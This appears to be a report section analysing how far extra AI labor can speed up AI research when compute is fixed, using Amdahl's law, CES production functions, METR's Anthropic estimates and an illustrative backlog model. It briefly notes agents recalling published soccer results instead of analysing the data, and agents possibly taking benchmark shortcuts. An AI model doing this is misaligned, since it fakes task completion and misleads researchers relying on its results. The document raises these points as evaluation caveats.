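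### Why a successful rerun proves little

AI systems have become very good at reproducing published results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can use the code and data behind a paper to rerun the analysis and report the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

CORE-Bench's public leaderboard lists a score of 77.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code on the hardest level, at a cost of $87 for the whole test. Grading errors made this score too low. After correcting them by hand, the organizers announced that this setup had solved CORE-Bench. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan (2026) caution that accuracy alone doesn't show whether agents take shortcuts, work reliably or succeed with unfamiliar code.

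A laboratory can therefore have an agent rerun every reanalysis for a few dollars, which should catch missing files and misreported numbers. A rerun can't catch a chance pattern, because the same code run on the same data will find the pattern again. After one successful rerun, further reruns add almost nothing.

### Registers, sealed runs and fresh data

A register of questions reduces duplication. Before starting, each analyst writes down the question, the data and the planned analysis. Later analysts either choose a question nobody has taken or volunteer to check an existing one. The register also shows how many tests people have tried. Five significant results from six tests are impressive, but a hundred tests would produce about five by chance at the 5% significance level, even if there were no real effects.

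Sharing answers early is riskier than sharing questions, because a checker who knows the first answer may be biased toward it. Sharing early can still help when agents are searching for a solution and have a reliable way to score it. In one Anthropic project, parallel agents that shared findings studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with 23% for two researchers in a week. Anthropic's account doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the 800 hours the agents spent.

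Held-back runs guard against patterns that arise by chance, but with many analysts, someone outside the analysis should keep the results of those runs sealed. Analysts submit written predictions, and that person tells them only whether each one passed. That person also has to limit the number of attempts, because if each false claim has a 5% chance of passing, more attempts make it more likely that at least one will pass.

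Sealing works badly for runs that are already public. In pilot tests by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. Results from well-known training runs may also be in models' training data.

For an independent check, a second analyst should receive the question and the data but not the first answer, and should preferably use a different model. Agents can also test whether a result depends on unreported choices. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them decide the rest. The new estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the unreported choices had little effect on the result in that case.

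Miao and colleagues use agents to map the range of reasonable analyses. Their *m-value* is the probability that such an analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of that range, compared with the 5% expected if teams had reported analyses at random. A low m-value is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove an error, because a correct analysis will look extreme if most agents share a mistake.

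The strongest check is to train new runs after the search is over. In the example with 100 useless settings, five appeared to matter. Each has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant effect in the same direction in fresh data, so all five would probably fail the check. By the earlier rule for the number of seeds, a factorial design with about 32 runs could test all five for effects as large as the variation between repeated runs. Those runs need experiment compute, no matter how little compute the search used.

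## How far this work extends useful parallel labor when compute is fixed

Confirming a pattern found in old logs takes new runs, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of GPUs can do only a limited number. More researchers can still speed up the work between runs, such as planning, debugging and analysis. How much that helps depends first on how long the runs take.

### A time limit on each project

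Suppose a share s of a project's duration goes to work that needs little compute, and extra labor makes that work k times as fast. The project as a whole then goes

1/(1 − s + s/k)

times as fast, a result computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If s is 60%, making the work ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 2.2, and a hundred times as fast by 2.46. Even if the work took no time at all, the factor would be only 2.5, because the runs still take 40% of the original time. The 60% is only an example, taken from one definition of compute-light work in the invented week above.

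METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives one measured value for k. In this pilot, people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, which makes k about 1.8. If all the compute-light work in the example sped up that much, the project would go 1.4 times as fast. The pilot compares two assistants, so it doesn't show what a larger team would gain.

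A faster project doesn't always mean more output for the laboratory. Suppose a team uses its GPUs two days out of five and spends the other three planning and analyzing. If those three days shrink to nothing, the GPUs can run all week, and the team finishes 2.5 times as many projects. But if other teams were already using the GPUs on those three days, the faster project only moves ahead of someone else's in the queue. More labor can then help only by making each run more valuable, wasting fewer runs, or learning more from old ones.

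### The CES production function

Economists describe how inputs combine with production functions. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which measures how easily one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is labor, both set to 1 today, and Y is the pace of progress relative to today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with K fixed, Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, unlimited labor would make progress at most 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today.

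Tom Davidson uses this formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) to ask how far AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. The table gives the output for fixed compute and equal weights.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
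| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of ρ changes the answer by less than a factor of two with ten times the labor, but by a factor of 16 with a thousand times the labor. Even getting halfway to a ceiling can take far more labor than is available today. At ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling is 32, it would take about 14,000 times as much.

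The ceiling depends heavily on the weight α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. At ρ = −0.2, raising compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Over the past decade compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two inputs are easy to exchange, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute. If companies need them in fixed proportions, the price should have made little difference. The regression is

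ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. With 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, σ came out at 2.58. At that value there is no ceiling, and with equal weights a hundredfold increase in labor would raise output about 35-fold.

The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown so much. The estimated elasticity, σ, was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

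Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. The second regression holds training compute constant, so research compute can't vary either and the estimate reflects only changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the ratio would distort the results if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it was the same at every company in every year.

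In the first version, adding training compute to the regression eliminated the effect, though it should not have changed σ much if raw compute were the right input. Both versions also count all staff, including those who do no research, and treat them as equally able.

### The case that compute binds late

Davidson thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4. Most of these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labor is a huge extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize in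 days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective size of the largest training runs by the same factor, so a laboratory that has to test ideas near that size can't run any more experiments than before. Davidson replies that training runs have long grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. His comparison uses world compute, though, and an individual company could have kept up by buying a larger share of it.

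Davidson rejects low values of ρ mainly because the limits they imply look too low to him. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible, because abundant labor could stop bad experiments early, run smaller ones, make every piece of software faster, and find better ideas. He is therefore choosing the parameter by judging which limits are plausible. Someone who thinks a tenfold limit is realistic can use the same method to get a ρ of about −0.3, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could do this.

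Part of the case depends on better researchers, so it doesn't apply to parallel labor. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, an effect that adding a thousand median employees would not have.

He concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages, when AI labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, because changing ρ from −0.2 to 0 makes little difference there. The table only partly supports this, since at 1,000 times the labor, ρ = −0.2 gives 10 and ρ = 0 gives 32. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion in AI progress despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware.

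Another difficulty with the CES formula is that it is symmetric. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, unlimited compute would make today's staff at most 5.7 times as productive. Companies don't act as if they were close to such a limit. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as You reports. This spending is evidence against a strongly negative ρ for raw compute, but not against the version with large experiments, because larger models use up much of the additional compute.

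*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, so no amount of extra labor speeds it up in its model. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and convenient, not as established by its data.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simpler rule for research on algorithms:

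pace of progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same and labor rises fourfold, progress is about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). He is unsure of the exponents and considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast, respectively. He expects the rule to hold roughly for increases of less than 30-fold. Beyond that, labor and compute may substitute for each other less easily.

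Labor in this rule means serial labor, so a fourfold increase means that every employee does everything four times as fast, including thinking, typing and sitting in meetings. Quadrupling the number of employees instead quadruples parallel labor, which Greenblatt considers much less useful. If each step of an investigation depends on the one before, a faster researcher finishes sooner, but additional researchers have to wait for each other.

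Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also distinguishes speeding up researchers from adding more of them. She compares a tenfold gain from AI to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research that much no matter how many people it hired.

Applying the rule to parallel labor requires converting team size into an equivalent speedup for one researcher. No source here provides that conversion. Purely for illustration, suppose n researchers get as much done as one researcher working √n times as fast.

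| Increase | If labor is that much faster | If the team is that much larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 13 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 6.7 |

Two of the three figures for faster labor fall outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts his rule. Still, the gap between the columns shows how misleading it would be to put the number of AI agents directly into the formula.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that any fixed exponent can describe very large teams. A second team that writes the same paper as the first adds no new research, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. He therefore treats useful research effort as the smaller of the number of researchers available and the number that current methods can keep busy with different tasks. Beyond the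 second number, more researchers add nothing until the methods improve.

Trammell gives two reasons why the limit is finite. Some computations in training must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI agents may find this easier than people do, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs directly. But copies of one model share its biases, and he thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

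Kinds of compute-light research differ in how many agents can usefully work in parallel. Agents reading logs rarely have to wait for each other, so the first limit on adding more is that they begin to duplicate each other's questions. Tracing a single bug is more sequential, because each test depends on the last result. Trammell doesn't estimate where the limit lies for any kind of research, and notes that hardly anyone has studied it.

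### What five researchers expected

The five researchers Forethought interviewed guessed that 900 times the labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. In the CES formula with equal weights, those guesses correspond to ρ from about −1 to −0.07, which covers almost the whole range under dispute. Much of that labor was serial, because each digital copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. Thirty times as many people at normal speed would presumably achieve far less. Compute also kept growing in the scenario, so the guesses are not forecasts for fixed compute.

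The interviewees estimated the gain from bug-free experiments at anywhere from 5% to a factor of five. Their estimates differ partly because they were thinking of different kinds of work. Reinforcement learning experiments tend to have more bugs than others, so they would benefit more. Large experiments lose little time to bugs because teams usually test them at a small scale first.

They disagreed as much about experiment design. One said that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant labor might make it possible to find more of those few. If a fifth of a laboratory's experiments produce four fifths of the value, replacing the rest with equally good ones would quadruple the value of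 the same GPU time. That requires enough good ideas and some way to recognize them in advance, and the first interviewee's objection is that there may be no such way.

Interviewees also disagreed about how much could be gained by allocating GPUs better. One saw little left to gain, at least for large experiments. Another expected large gains if AI workers avoided the misaligned goals and slow communication of human companies.

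Compute might limit some kinds of research less than others. One interviewee pointed to prompting and to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The same person said that talent limits fine-tuning more than compute does. The study covered only five people, all found through the interviewers' own contacts, so the interviewees' reasoning is more useful than the study's numbers.

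### What Anthropic's acceleration can show

METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main figure behind this conclusion, given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

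*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

Cotra estimates how much more labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress if experiment compute grew no faster than before. Better software and more training compute both improve models, so if only software progress sped up, it would have to go 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor would have to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

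Tadepalli questions that assumption. When AI makes researchers more productive, each GPU becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test on it, so a company should buy more research compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, if the price of compute stays the same, the best response to K times the labor is K times the compute. Progress then goes K times as fast, with labor contributing a factor of K^0.55 and compute K^0.45. Doubling the pace would then take only 2 times the labor, compared with 3.5 times if compute stayed on its old path.

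Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, splits the 80% that METR credits to AI into 44 points for AI and 36 for research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because training a released model and testing ideas are separate uses of compute. One employee told METR that the researchers were now limited by ideas and compute rather than code.

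The weak point is the price of compute, because a company that wants more research GPUs quickly may have to pay more or take them from its customers. Under Greenblatt's rule, labor would account for 80% of the combined effect only if the cost of an additional GPU-hour rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. Tadepalli considers that increase too steep. The 55:45 split comes from Greenblatt's exponents, which are guesses, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The general point holds for any exponents that give compute a substantial role.

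Neither METR nor Tadepalli observed what happens when compute is fixed. METR compared two periods in which Anthropic's labor and compute were both growing, and Tadepalli used a formula to divide the result between them. You's finding that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year confirms that compute wasn't fixed. It doesn't prove Tadepalli right, because his argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, and the fourfold figure is an average growth rate for spending on all uses of compute.

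METR also reported observing no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep buying research compute. On that reading, the finding would not show whether a company that can't buy more would hit a bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the evidence that might settle the question is not public.

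Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. If every group also had the same number of GPU-hours, the experiment would directly measure what parallel labor adds when compute is fixed.

### An illustrative model of backlog, flow and waste

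Until someone runs such an experiment, a rough model can at least show which unknowns matter. The one below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, not estimates. It takes a laboratory whose GPUs are always busy and sets its present yearly output to 1. More labor can help in three ways:

- Past runs contain a backlog of findings that nobody has had time to extract. Each can be found only once.
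- New runs bring a yearly flow of results. More labor can make each run more valuable through better choices, fuller analysis and sharing runs among more questions.
- Checking and diagnosis can prevent wasted runs, up to the ceiling of 1/(1 − w), where w is the share of compute wasted.

If labor is x times today's, it secures a share p of these possible gains each year:

p = (x − 1)/(x − 1 + h)

The constant h is the amount of extra labor that secures half of them. The curve flattens because analysts duplicate each other's work and take the best opportunities first.

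| Assumption | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog, in years of today's output | 0.5 | 3 |
| Largest possible gain in the value of each run | 25% | 300% |
| Largest possible gain from avoided waste | 5.6% | 25% |
| Extra labor that secures half the gains (h) | 50 times today's | 10 times today's |

The 300% figure comes from the case above in which every experiment becomes as good as the best fifth. The cautious figure for waste is based on a laboratory that wastes 10% of its compute and can prevent half of that waste. The generous figure is based on one that wastes 20% and can prevent all of it.

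With 100 times the labor under the generous assumptions, p is 99/109, or 0.908. The yearly flow rises to (1 + 0.908 × 0.25) × (1 + 0.908 × 3), which is 4.57. The backlog adds 0.908 × 3, or 2.72, in the first year, but only 0.25 in the second because little of it is left.

| Labor | Cautious, first year | Cautious, lasting | Generous, first year | Generous, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.12 | 1.05 | 4.13 | 2.71 |
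| 100 times | 1.54 | 1.21 | 7.30 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 times | 1.78 | 1.30 | 7.92 | 4.95 |
| No limit | 1.82 | 1.32 | 8.00 | 5.00 |

"Lasting" means the yearly output once the backlog is gone. A laboratory that judged its new workforce by the first year would overestimate the permanent gain. The generous case is close to the CES results for ρ = −0.4, while the cautious case is below every row of the CES table. Equal weights in the CES formula imply that a little more labor helps as much as a little more compute, but in the cautious case the laboratory is already much shorter of compute than of people.

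We can see which assumption matters most by starting from the cautious case with 100 times the labor and making one assumption generous at a time. Today's labor would produce an output of 5 over five years.

| Assumption made generous | Total output over five years |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Extra labor needed | 6.9 |
| Avoided waste | 7.3 |
| Backlog | 9.0 |
| Value of each run | 16.0 |
| All four | 25.9 |

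The value of each run matters far more than the other factors, because the gain recurs every year and has no obvious low ceiling. Even if the laboratory wasted half its compute and extra labor prevented all of that waste, the total would reach only 10.2. The backlog matters nearly as much as the value of each run in the first year, but its effect then fades. So the interviewees' disagreement about experiment design matters more than their disagreement about bugs.

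The model omits findings that reduce the compute later experiments need. If better algorithms let the same GPUs run more useful experiments each year, analysts would have more work. The model also holds each researcher's ability constant. More capable AI systems might choose experiments better than today's best researchers, which would push the gain per run above 300%.

Whether the additional researchers are worth adding depends on what they cost. In the generous case, each extra workforce the size of the present one adds an average of 19% of today's output as labor grows from 1 to 10 times its present level, 2% from 10 to 100 times, and 0.04% from 100 to 1,000 times. No company would hire people for a 0.04% gain per workforce. A company might run AI agents for that gain if the tokens for each extra workforce cost less than 0.04% of what its research is worth, and if the agents didn't use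 chips that could run experiments instead.
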